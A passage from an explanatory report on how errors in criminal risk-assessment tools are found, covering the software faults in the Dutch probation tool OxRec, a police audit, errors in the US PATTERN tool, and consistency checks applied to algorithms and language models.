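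The same reasoning weakens the case for excluding the three points tables from the Act. The Act excludes systems that follow rules defined solely by people, but Bijlsma and colleagues think this exception was meant for simple software, such as a database that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. The points tables also came from statistical research. Their developers looked for the characteristics most closely related to reoffending and gave each a fixed number of points. The American PSA shows how hard it can be to separate rules defined by people from statistical models, because its points are rounded regression results.

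A broad reading of the AI Act would extend it to ordinary statistical formulas in education, lending and medicine. A narrow reading would exclude scores that can affect a person's liberty, although the Act lists this use as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues don't choose between the two readings and point out that the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide. The European Commission's guidelines favour the broad reading but aren't binding. The American memorandum's definition is clearer that no system is too simple to count as AI, but it too excludes systems that only follow human-defined rules.

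The Inspectorate's case for including OxRec seems stronger than its case for excluding the other tools, at least if the aim is to find errors. The probation organisations had no evidence that anyone had validated STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007 on a Dutch population. Researchers had validated STATIC-99R there, but with data from 1995 to 2002 and without checking its calibration. The Inspectorate's distinction would therefore exempt the less tested tools from the Act's duties. The definition also covers only machine-based systems. Bijlsma and colleagues note that it may therefore exclude a tool that staff fill in on paper, even if the same questions and points are covered on a screen.

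Other laws apply whichever reading prevails. European privacy law requires a data protection impact assessment for tools that profile people, which is a written account of the risks to privacy and the measures against them. Even a thorough assessment doesn't have to compare predictions with outcomes. The Inspectorate found no such assessment for any of the four tools. The probation organisations had one for their advisory work as a whole, but it didn't mention algorithms.

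Dutch equality law is more demanding. OxRec uses a person's income and a score for their neighbourhood, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers both likely stand-ins for race or nationality. An agency may use such characteristics only under strict conditions. Among other things, it must show that they substantially improve the tool, by comparing the tool's predictions with and without them. The Inspectorate found that nobody had made this comparison. The probation organisations had described the neighbourhood score's effect as minimal, changing the probabilities by 0 to 2% on average, which makes it hard to argue that the tool needs it.

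### An auditor looks at the police

These duties mostly leave an agency to check itself. An outside auditor can examine whether it has done so, as the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) did for a police system called iTrechter in its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). iTrechter searches data from sensors, such as cameras that read number plates, for patterns, called profiles, that the police associate with particular crimes. A match is called a "hit". The auditors studied the system's use by a team that patrols motorways and other main routes. Officers choose which hits to follow up, and they need further grounds for suspicion before they can use their powers.

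The auditors checked how well the police controlled 48 risks in governance, data and modelling, privacy, and IT management. The police controlled most of them fully or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each profile, no profile may run for more than a year, and the team often discusses its profiles with the people who build them. But the police had not carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires, and their procedure for approving profiles didn't address indirect discrimination. For five years, they had also been planning to replace the ageing software.

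The police didn't track what happened after a hit on this team's profiles, which was the most important gap for detecting errors. They couldn't tell the auditors how many hits officers had followed up, or how many of those had led to a result. Suppose a profile produces 1,000 hits in a year, and officers follow up 100 and find an offence in 20. If the team kept records, it would know that one in five of the hits it followed up was right, but not how many of the other 900 were. It can't distinguish this profile from one that is right once in a hundred times without those records. The team adjusts its profiles based on experience, but officers may remember successful stops better than fruitless ones.

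The auditors checked whether the police had controls in place, but did not measure iTrechter's accuracy themselves. A favourable result on most of the 48 risks is therefore possible even if a profile is usually wrong. The records were missing only for the profiles this team uses, not across the police in general, which suggests that recording the results of hits is feasible.

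## What have official reviews found when they opened the tools?

The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate examined the probation organisations' tool, OxRec, more closely than the Court of Audit had examined iTrechter, and read the program code. It found that the software had miscalculated people's risk since the organisations adopted it in 2018. Four years before the Inspectorate's investigation, independent reviewers had found similar errors in PATTERN, the tool US federal prisons use.

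### Three faults in OxRec's software

OxRec uses 13 facts about a person to estimate the probability of reoffending within one year and within two, both for any offence and for violent offences. The software adds up the weights assigned to the answers, uses a formula to convert the total into a percentage, and sorts the percentage into a category. For any reoffending, a risk below 30% is "low", 30% to 50% is "medium" and anything higher is "high". For violent reoffending, the limits are 10% and 30%. Staff used the tool more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and the software automatically copied the percentage and the category into each report.

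The tool's developers at the University of Oxford had published the weights and formulas. For *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, inspectors compared them with the probation organisations' code and design documents and found three faults that had been there since 2018.

In the most serious error, the software swapped OxRec's two formulas, using the one for prisoners on people who were not in prison and the other on prisoners. This made prisoners' predicted risk too low and other people's too high.

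Another fault was that the code gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 in the calculation for any reoffending, instead of the published 0.571. This type of formula multiplies the reoffending rate by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the weight, so the correct weight raises the rate by 77% and the wrong one by only 67%. On its own, this error would lower a 40% risk to about 38%, which hardly matters, but it would also lower a 51% risk to just below 50%, changing its category from "high" to "medium".

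The software also treated prisoners held for less than six months as people who were not in prison. That should have given them the wrong formula, but because of the swap they got the right one. Repairing only the swap would therefore give them the wrong formula. The probation organisations repaired the swap in autumn 2025, according to a letter to parliament from the justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid), *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The letter mentions a few other adjustments without listing them, so it's unclear from the letter whether these prisoners now get the right formula.

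### Swedish weights and Dutch answers

The Inspectorate also found problems that fixing the software would not have solved. OxRec's weights are based on Swedish prisoners' records from 2001 to 2009. Before adopting OxRec, the Dutch organisations asked its developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden.

OxRec also greatly overestimated Dutch reoffending, so the developers lowered everyone's predicted risk by the same factor. That corrected the average prediction but left the ranking and the Swedish weights unchanged.

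Eleven of the 13 characteristics had different definitions in the two countries. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch probation staff also count volunteers and people who look after their children as employed. The software gives volunteers the weight calculated for paid workers, although nobody knows whether volunteering goes with the same reduction in risk. The researchers who ran the Dutch test thought the changed definitions might have contributed to the lower AUC.

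The Dutch version also omits two of the original model's characteristics. One is migration background, which the organisations removed to avoid discrimination. Instead of refitting the model without it, the developers gave every person 30.75% of its weight, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners with a migration background. The other is severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch test data didn't record it, so the software scores everyone as if they didn't have it, and staff can't enter it. People with psychosis therefore get a lower score than the original model would give them.

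Filling in an average like this is reasonable when a researcher wants the total risk of a large group. It doesn't work for individuals, because it gives the same value to people who have the characteristic and people who don't. The usual remedy is to refit the model without the missing characteristics, which changes all the other weights. The Inspectorate pointed out that the organisations could have done this with the data they had collected since 2018.

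Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputes part of this criticism. NL Times (2026) quotes him as saying that it is wrong to claim the algorithm relies on older Swedish data, because the developers revised and adapted it for the Dutch population and published the results. The two positions are compatible, since Dutch data determined the general level of the predictions, but the weight given to each characteristic still comes from Swedish data. Foreign weights aren't necessarily bad, and an AUC of 0.68 is similar to what the American PSA achieved in Missoula. But without a model refitted on Dutch data for comparison, it isn't clear how much accuracy OxRec loses by using the Swedish weights.

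The inspectors found no software faults in the three points tables for sexual offences, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. But the manuals require a combined score when staff use more than one of them, and the software doesn't calculate it. Staff have to adjust the category themselves, for example by raising the STATIC-99R result one level if STABLE-2007 is "high".

The labels can also mislead. STATIC-99R labels a risk of 19.6% or more "high", but staff see only the label. A risk of 25% would be "high" on STATIC-99R, but on OxRec it would be "medium" for violent reoffending and "low" for any reoffending. Different thresholds may be sensible because the tools predict different events, but someone who reads "high" in a report can't tell which percentage it stands for.

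### What the 21% refers to

The inspectors used a computer simulation to measure the combined effect of the software faults and the two missing characteristics. They calculated each risk twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation software did it:

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
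| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average error where risk was too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error where risk was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Largest errors | more than 15 points | about 5 points |

The effect on violent reoffending was smaller because the formulas for prisoners and other people differ less there, so swapping them did less damage.

In a simulation by the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, about 21% of the results for any reoffending were in the wrong category. The inspectorate's press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), rounds this up to about a quarter and applies it to the recommendations that probation staff made. The simulation doesn't support that claim, because the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and Annex B of the full report describes no weighting by how often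 each combination occurs among real people.

A combination that fits nobody therefore counts as much as one that fits thousands of people. Half the combinations are for women, although most people on probation are men. The comparison also requires severe mental illness to be one of the inputs, so presumably about half the combinations include it. Suppose the faults put 30% of the combinations with severe mental illness in the wrong category, and 12% of those without it. With equal numbers of each, 21% of all combinations would be in the wrong category. But if only 5% of real clients have such an illness, about 13% of clients would be.

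The real share could also be higher than 21%, for instance if many clients have a risk close to 30% or 50%, where a small error changes the category. Multiplying 43,500 assessments a year by 21% gives about 9,000, but this is not a reliable estimate of how many people were affected.

"Correct" here means only that a result matches the developers' design. The simulation proves that the software departed from that design, but it can't show how many people's actual risk the tool got wrong. The Dutch test had also left out severe mental illness and migration background, so nobody has shown that the full formula predicts well in the Netherlands.

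The probation organisations could run the answers stored since 2018 through corrected software to get a much better estimate of how many people were affected. This wouldn't fully correct the scores of people with psychosis, because the form never included a question about psychosis, but it would show how many people the swap and the wrong drug weight had put in the wrong category.

In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, Van Bruggen (2026), the state secretary for justice, told parliament that nobody can establish afterwards whether the faults in the probation service's algorithms led staff to give different advice, because a human judgement can't be reconstructed. It is still possible to establish whether the faults changed the scores.

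In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a member of parliament asked whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier punishment because of an algorithm. The state secretary answered no, but this offers little reassurance because the ministry believes such cases can't be identified. The ministry acknowledges in a briefing note, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial.

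### Seven years without anyone noticing

The test on Dutch data could not have revealed the software faults. The developers ran it before the organisations started using the tool, so it tested the published formula, not the software staff would later use. The organisations never validated OxRec again after 2018.

A later validation would have found the swap only if it had checked prisoners separately. Suppose that 45% of 1,000 prisoners reoffend and 35% of 1,000 other people do, and that the software swaps the two percentages. It predicts 350 reoffences among the prisoners, where 450 occur, and 450 among the others, where 350 occur, so the predicted total of 800 is correct. If the two formulas differ only in the level of risk they assign, the AUC within each group is also unaffected. But a gap of 100 reoffences among 1,000 prisoners is far too large to be due to chance, and the organisations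 could have started looking for it by about 2021, when two-year outcomes existed for the first people they had scored.

*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reports that knowledge about algorithms was scattered across three organisations, and that no person or committee was responsible for using and maintaining them. The organisations also had too few software tests to detect the faults.

Outsiders examined OxRec, but they looked mainly at its published design. In 2020 the legal scholar Gijs van Dijck argued that its neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, and members of parliament questioned the minister. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the minister described OxRec as an aid that helped staff look critically at their own judgement. Outsiders could debate the published formula, but they couldn't learn from it that the probation organisations were running something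 else.

Staff were poorly placed to notice errors because they often don't learn whether the people they assessed reoffended, and the software doesn't show them how much each answer contributed to the percentage. They can't detect a 5-point error in one person's risk without a separate calculation.

The training material also discouraged staff from doubting the tool. An internal podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, and that they shouldn't simply disregard OxRec. If the tool rated someone "low" and the probation officer thought "medium", the podcast said, the officer could check whether the percentage was only a point or two below the limit for "medium" and adjust their judgement accordingly. In the simulation, however, the percentages for any reoffending that were too low were off by almost 5 points on average, so a gap of a point or two meant very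 little.

The order of the steps on the screen gave OxRec further influence, because staff saw its result immediately before they had to enter their own conclusion. In 2023 and 2024 the two agreed in 78% of cases. Nobody recorded what staff would have concluded without the tool, so this figure doesn't show that they copied it. The inspectors interviewed only five probation officers. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and could be decisive when they were unsure, while others stressed that they still had to justify their conclusion in full and could reach a different one from the tool's.

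### Pausing OxRec

The Inspectorate told the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025 and recommended suspending OxRec if they couldn't repair it quickly. The organisations paused it on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. Van Bruggen explained that the change affected the daily work of many staff, and that pausing earlier would not have been responsible without new working arrangements. Staff therefore kept using software that applied the wrong formulas until it was repaired in the autumn, although they could have been told about the problem.

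During the pause, staff assess risk with the questionnaire they already used, which covers nine areas including housing, finances and addiction. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, checks such as a second person's review of the advice have replaced OxRec at the end of the process. The organisations therefore rely on the judgement that was compared to a coin toss in their podcast. A colleague may catch a missed fact or a weak argument, but two people with the same training and file can easily make the same mistake.

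The organisations intend to bring OxRec back after checking all the software and investigating whether any of its characteristics discriminate. The ministry promised parliament an update in autumn 2026, including how any changes to the algorithms affect public safety. As of early December, no published update was easy to find, though one may exist.

### The errors in PATTERN

The US First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to create a system for assessing federal prisoners' risk of reoffending. Prisons began using the resulting tool, PATTERN, in January 2020. It gives points for fixed facts, such as criminal history, and for things that can change in prison, such as misconduct and completed programmes. Each person is classed as minimum, low, medium or high risk based on their total.

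A prisoner's risk level can affect how soon they leave. Prisoners in approved programmes earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of participation, or 15 if they have stayed at minimum or low risk. After 360 days, that adds up to 120 or 180 days of credit. Prisoners at medium or high risk generally can't use their credits to leave early unless a warden approves.

Independent reviewers examined version 1.2 for the department in 2021 and found errors in its coding, which turns prison records into the answers the tool uses, and in its scoring, which turns those answers into points. When the reviewers corrected the errors, 10.9% of men and 9.8% of women moved to another risk level.

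These percentages are smaller than the Dutch 21%, but they refer to people, while the Dutch figure refers to possible combinations of answers. Among 1,000 men, about 109 had been at the wrong level according to the tool's own rules. As with OxRec, these figures measure departures from the tool's design. A man who moved from medium to low should have been at the lower level under the published rules, but he could still get into trouble.

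The errors in PATTERN came to light within about two years, compared with seven for OxRec. A likely reason is that the Act requires a review of the system every year. Anyone who validates a tool from prison records has to reconstruct the scores, and a score that doesn't match the published rules can reveal a mistake nobody was looking for.

### Testing a tool on people it never affected

In August 2024 the Justice Department published a new validation of PATTERN, covering people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. PATTERN's AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, higher than OxRec's in the Netherlands. It overpredicted reoffending for some groups, which can put their members in a higher risk level than their actual risk justifies.

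Part of the follow-up period fell during the pandemic, when police made fewer arrests, which may explain some of the overprediction. The overprediction would still be a reason to check whether predicted risk is also too high for the same groups among people released later.

The people in the study had left prison before PATTERN was in use, so analysts calculated their scores afterwards. The study tests whether the characteristics PATTERN uses were associated with reoffending in 2019. It can't show what happens once prisoners know that a lower score may get them out sooner and staff know what depends on their records.

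Completed programmes illustrate the problem. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 prisoners are highly motivated and have a 20% risk of reoffending, while the other 700 have a 40% risk. Before the tool exists, only the motivated ones complete a programme. Analysts correctly find that people with a completed programme have a 20% risk. Prisons then start rewarding completion, and 350 of the others sign up for the credits. If the programme itself doesn't change anyone's behaviour, the risk among the 650 people who complete it is:

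(300 × 20% + 350 × 40%) ÷ 650 = 200 ÷ 650 = 31%

The tool still predicts 20%. A validation on the earlier prisoners would show perfect calibration, because none of them had a reason to complete a programme just to improve their score. If the programme is effective and the new participants benefit more than earlier ones did, the tool will instead overstate their risk.

Staff may respond too. An officer who knows that a misconduct report could delay someone's release might write fewer reports for minor incidents, or might threaten to write one to keep order. Either would change what a clean record indicates about a person's risk.

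Calculating scores retrospectively can also miss faults in the software that prison staff use, because the analysts are testing their own calculation. The Dutch test before 2018 had the same limitation. The department could check for such faults by comparing the score in each prisoner's file with one recalculated from the same records. It could also test the original scores against outcomes, since PATTERN measures reoffending over three years and three-year outcomes now exist for people who had spent years in prison under the new system.

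### The report that expired and the check that did not

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the First Step Act in January 2026. By then, the Act's requirement that the Justice Department send Congress an annual report had expired.

A separate duty to review and validate the risk assessment system every year has no end date. The review must statistically validate the tools and compare reoffending rates among prisoners at the same risk level to find unwarranted differences between demographic groups. For example, if 20% of one group at medium risk reoffend and 35% of another do, the label means something different for each group. The Act doesn't specifically require anyone to compare the software with the published design, although the reviewers of version 1.2 found errors through that kind of check.

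Ending the report to Congress still matters for detecting errors. The Act required the report to include reoffending rates by the risk level prisoners had actually received, including at later reassessments. Those rates can show how the tool works after prisoners and staff have adapted to it. The department can publish them in its annual validation, but Congress no longer has a fixed date for receiving them.

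### Tests that would have found the faults sooner

In both countries, reviewers found the errors by comparing code and data with the published design. They didn't need another predictor of similar ability, and they could have found the software faults without outcome data. The method works for any formula, whether or not the law counts it as AI. Bijlsma and colleagues leave that legal question open for OxRec.

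The Dutch simulation is a model for such a test, though a poor estimate of how many people were affected. A programmer writes a second version of the tool from the published papers and runs every possible combination of answers through both versions. An ordinary computer can run the 2.9 million combinations quickly, and any difference other than rounding needs an explanation. The programmer should not work from the organisation's specification, because both versions would then contain any mistake in it.

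Comparing the wrong drug weight in the code, 0.512, with the 0.571 in the paper takes a minute. An agency that waited for outcomes instead would need complete data on roughly 6,000 people with drug problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between a predicted 38% and an actual 40%. Even then, analysts might attribute the gap to differences between Sweden and the Netherlands.

| Fault | Test that would have revealed it | When it was possible |
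|---|---|---|
| OxRec: swapped formulas | Calculate one prisoner's risk and one other person's risk by hand and compare them with the software's results | Before use in 2018 |
| | Compare predicted and actual reoffending separately for prisoners and others | From about 2021 |
| OxRec: wrong drug weight | Compare every number in the code with the published weights | Before use in 2018 |
| OxRec: short-term prisoners in the wrong group | Check which formula the software selects for someone held for five months and someone held for seven | Before use in 2018 |
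| OxRec: changed definitions | Compare the instructions for staff with the definitions in the original study, then refit the model where they differ | Before use in 2018 |
| OxRec: missing severe mental illness | Check that every characteristic in the published model has a place on the form | Before use in 2018 |
| PATTERN 1.2: scoring and coding errors | Have two teams calculate scores separately from the same prison records and compare them | Before version 1.2 came into use |

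The organisations would have to repeat the software tests after every change, including repairs, since correcting only OxRec's swap would have applied the wrong formula to short-term prisoners. Software that passes every test can still predict badly. If the Dutch programmers had copied every formula and weight correctly in 2018, OxRec would still have had Swedish weights, an AUC of about 0.68 and no evidence that it remained accurate in later years.

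## Can contradictions in a tool's own answers reveal errors?

The reviewers of OxRec found its faults by comparing the code with a published formula. An agency can't do that if the supplier keeps the formula secret, or if the tool is a machine-learned model too complicated to read. But it can still run related cases through the tool and compare the answers, which is called a consistency check. Suppose a tool estimates a 34% risk of rearrest for a man with two convictions, and 28% when a clerk adds a third conviction and changes nothing else. If a third conviction can't lower the risk, at least one of the answers is wrong, even though nobody knows the true risk in either case.

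The size of the contradiction sets a minimum on the error. Let r₂ and r₃ be the true risks with two and three convictions. Since r₃ is at least as high as r₂:

(34 − r₂) + (r₃ − 28) = 6 + (r₃ − r₂) ≥ 6

The two errors therefore add up to at least 6 percentage points, so at least one answer is wrong by 3 points or more. The arithmetic is similar when two rival predictors disagree, but here the agency needs only one tool. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, and both may be.

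### Programs whose correct output is unknown

The idea comes from software engineering. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, considered programs whose output nobody can practically verify, such as one that finds the shortest route across a large network. A tester can run the program again with the start and the destination swapped. If every road runs both ways, the distance must be the same. The tester can also pick a point along the route and ask for the distance from the start to that point and from that point to the destination. The two must add up to the original total. The method works both before software is released and once it is in use.

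Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, applied this method to tax law. Working out the correct tax for one person can take an expert, but testers can derive rules for comparing people from the legal principle that similar cases deserve similar rulings. With tax experts, the researchers wrote 16 such rules for OpenTaxSolver, a free American program. In 2020, for example, married people who filed separately could not receive the earned income tax credit, so claiming it should not have helped them. The 2020 version broke this rule in most of the test cases. It also ignored the credit's income limit for couples filing jointly. The 2018 and 2019 versions had passed both tests, so these errors were new in 2020. The researchers' tool could generate more than 18,000 test cases for a rule in 15 minutes.

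### Rules a court could use

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give a general form for these rules. If the inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, then the correct answers must stand in a relation Q, so the tool's answers should too:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here f(x) is the tool's answer to case x. In the example of the man with an added conviction, P means that the two forms are identical except that the second has one more conviction, and Q means that the tool's risk for the second form is at least as high as for the first.

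| Change or comparison | Rule | Why it should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Add a conviction | Risk must not fall | An assumption about people, or a principle of fairness |
| Reword a statement without changing its meaning | Risk must not change | The facts are the same |
| Compare violent rearrest with any rearrest | The violent risk must not be higher | Every violent rearrest is also a rearrest |
| Compare one year with two years | The one-year risk must not be higher | Anyone rearrested in the first year is also rearrested within two |
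| Compare attending every hearing with missing at least one | The risks must add up to 100% | Exactly one of them will happen |

The last three rules follow from the meaning of probability, provided that both predictions use the same definitions and starting date. An agency can check them without inventing cases, using the percentages it already prints. In Montana's sample report, the defendant has a 25% risk of a new arrest and a 4% risk of a new arrest for violence. The report passes because the second risk is no higher than the first. OxRec gives four percentages for each person, which allow four such comparisons.

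### Turning a rule into a test

For the rule about added convictions, an agency could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 2,000 completed forms at random from the past year.
2. Copy each form and add one conviction. Update every answer that depends on it, such as "any prior conviction", and discard pairs that could not exist.
3. Run all the forms through the software that staff use, each as a separate case.
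4. Count a violation when the risk falls by more than a set tolerance.
5. Report the number of violations, the largest fall, and how many pairs cross a cut-off that affects decisions.

The tolerance depends on the tool. A formula gives the same answer every time, so the agency needs to allow only for rounding. A language model may give different answers to the same question. If its answers to unchanged forms vary by 3 points, a fall of 2 points is within its normal variation, but a fall of 10 needs an explanation.

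If 30 of the 2,000 pairs break the rule, and the rule is correct, at least 30 of the 4,000 scores are wrong. If no pair breaks the rule, the agency can be about 95% confident that the violation rate is below 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. A rate that low could still affect 60 people a year in a service that scores 40,000.

Some of the wrong scores may also belong only to the invented copies. A violation matters more if real people have the same answers as the copy, so the agency should check its files for such people.

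Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, tested models they had trained on the Florida COMPAS data for such contradictions. They wrote 12 rules, including one that more felonies must not lower the predicted risk, and generated 5,000 pairs of inputs for each. A neural network broke seven of the rules, and a decision tree broke six. On average, the network broke one rule in about 620 of the 5,000 pairs and another in fewer than one. The models' overall accuracy, 74% for the network and 72% for the tree, did not reveal these violations.

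### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues asked whether consistency checks could find mistakes in systems that outperform any human who might judge them. They began with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Few people can say whether a rating of 0.3 is correct, but even a beginner can see that some positions must have the same rating.

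The researchers tested 200,000 generated positions without pawns, where turning or reflecting the board changes nothing. They ran the other checks on 400,000 positions from a database of games:

| What changed | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Program's own recommended move played | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
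| Only legal move played | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| The two players' positions exchanged | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were extreme. In one position from a master-level game, the program estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, then estimated the chance at 0% after Black played it. Having the program search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A method that evolved positions to produce contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

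Stockfish, another leading program, also sometimes failed all the checks. But how often such failures appear depends on the test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that when researchers repeated an earlier consistency test of Stockfish with deeper searches and positions from real games, they found it much more consistent.

In the forecasting experiment, Fluri and colleagues put 380 questions about future events, in 1,220 variants, to two OpenAI language models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They measured each contradiction on a scale from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. For an event and its opposite, the contradiction is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

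| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo: strong violations | GPT-4: strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording changes nothing | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations the researchers had found by rewording, based on a test in which they asked exactly the same question four times.

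In the legal experiments, the researchers first tested a model that predicted whether the facts of a case showed a human rights violation. They reworded one fact in each of 500 cases. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. An agency that rewords sentences at random could therefore miss most of a tool's weaknesses.

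The bail experiment used 1,560 real suspects from the COMPAS data. For each suspect, the researchers created five versions with a worse record and five with a better one by changing one or two of four facts: the current charge and the numbers of earlier crimes, juvenile felony charges and juvenile misdemeanour charges. They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether the person in each description should get bail. They counted a contradiction when a worse record led to a more favourable answer, or a better record to a less favourable one.

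With the model's randomness setting at zero, the researchers found contradictions for 78 suspects, or 5%. Most involved an answer of "undecided", and only ten were outright reversals. In three of those, the model refused bail to the real suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. At a higher randomness setting, they found contradictions for 21 suspects, or 1.35%, including two reversals. The 5% is a share of suspects, each of whom had ten chances to produce a contradiction, so the rate per pair could have been as low as 0.5%. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the rate was low because the descriptions contained so few facts that the model could apply simple rules.

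### Newer models

These results come from language models that are long out of date. In later tests, models did much better on simple rules but still contradicted themselves on harder ones.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten rules and a stricter tolerance, under which giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite was enough to fail. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on opposites on more than half of the questions. On 27% of questions from prediction websites and 18% of those based on news articles, it also failed the rule that an event can't be more likely than something it implies. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported excellent scores for most of the models it tested, both on this kind of rule and on outcomes that exclude each other. Its test was probably easier, because it compared the probabilities a model gave to the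 outcomes of a single event, whereas Paleka and colleagues asked every question separately.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on a harder rule. Each model read a few records and estimated the probability of an event X. In separate questions, it estimated how likely a hidden factor z was, such as whether a news source was careful, and how likely X would be in each case. The answers should satisfy:

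P(X) = sum over every z of P(z) × P(X given z)

Answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were consistent to within 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. All seven models nearly always passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to 100%.

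Potash separated lasting contradictions from random variation by asking some questions in three wordings:

lasting contradiction² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − variance between wordings ÷ 3

Suppose the squared mean gaps average 25 and the variance between wordings is 48. With three wordings, random variation accounts for 48/3 = 16 of the 25, so the lasting part is √(25 − 16), or 3 percentage points. An agency can reduce the random part by asking several times and averaging the answers, but this doesn't reduce the lasting part.

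Large contradictions were a useful warning of error. Answers with a large gap between the direct estimate and the one assembled from the parts had two to five times the error of answers with almost no gap. But the direct estimate was usually the less accurate of the two for Gemini and the more accurate for Haiku and DeepSeek, so an agency can't adopt a general rule about which of two conflicting answers to believe.

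Recent evidence from legal tasks is mixed. *Judge AI* (2026) asked a GPT model whether to uphold convictions and found that precedent significantly affected its decisions, while a sympathetic defendant did not. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) found that existing legal language models were systematically sensitive to legally irrelevant changes. None of these experiments tested a tool that a court was using.

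### When the rule is mistaken

A contradiction proves an error only if the rule it breaks is true. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead of reoffending partly because they were unsure that every additional crime raises the probability of reoffending, but they considered it clearly unfair to grant bail because a defendant's record is worse, whatever that probability is.

*Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) found that in the Florida data, among people with two charges, recorded reoffending was higher for misdemeanours than for felonies. This may be due to small numbers, since few people have many charges. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) argues that a model which doesn't treat felonies as more serious than misdemeanours should not be used, partly because it could give people a reason to commit the worse offence. This argument is about justice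 and incentives, so it would hold even if the pattern in the data were real. An agency should therefore decide whether it is testing accuracy or fairness before it calls a violation a prediction error.

Help from the court can also make a sensible rule false, such as the rule that people with more missed hearings should get a higher predicted risk. Suppose people with two missed hearings have a 24% risk of missing the next one, and people with three have a 26% risk. The court offers a ride to everyone above 25%, which halves their risk, so the people with three missed hearings now have a 13% risk. A tool that correctly predicts what will happen gives them a lower risk than the people with two. The rule still holds for the risk without a ride, so the agency has to specify which risk the tool is meant to predict.

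### Passing without being right

A tool that gives everyone a 25% risk of rearrest and a 5% risk of violent rearrest breaks none of the rules about convictions, wording or violence, even though it doesn't distinguish between people. A tool that follows these rules would also still follow them if all its risk estimates were halved. Christakis and colleagues found that their models satisfied some rules only because they hardly used the relevant fact.

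The same thing happens with language models that grade other texts. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven models, which kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference but responded to only 31.9% of those that should have changed the verdict. A tool can also seem consistent because it refuses to answer. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes a small model that rarely contradicted itself but withheld 93% of its predictions. An agency should therefore include changes that ought to move the score in its tests, and count the cases in which the tool gives no answer.

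Simple points tables satisfy most of these rules automatically. If every conviction adds points, another conviction can't lower the total, and reading the table proves this for every possible defendant. Singh and Castillo guaranteed this in their models for Catalan prisons by allowing no negative points, and present it as an improvement on RisCanvi. But a consistency check can miss a weight that has the right sign and the wrong size. OxRec's incorrect weight for drug problems was still positive, so adding a drug problem still raised the predicted risk and the check would have found nothing.

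A developer can also train a tool to pass consistency checks. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to reconcile the forecasts of a system based on GPT-5.1, which still broke rules about opposites and nested events. The second model used the reasoning behind the forecasts, and it cut the measured contradictions by 82% to 90% and the average squared error by 9.3%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but reduced the error by only 2.8%. A language model not trained for the task also removed every contradiction but increased the error by 4%.

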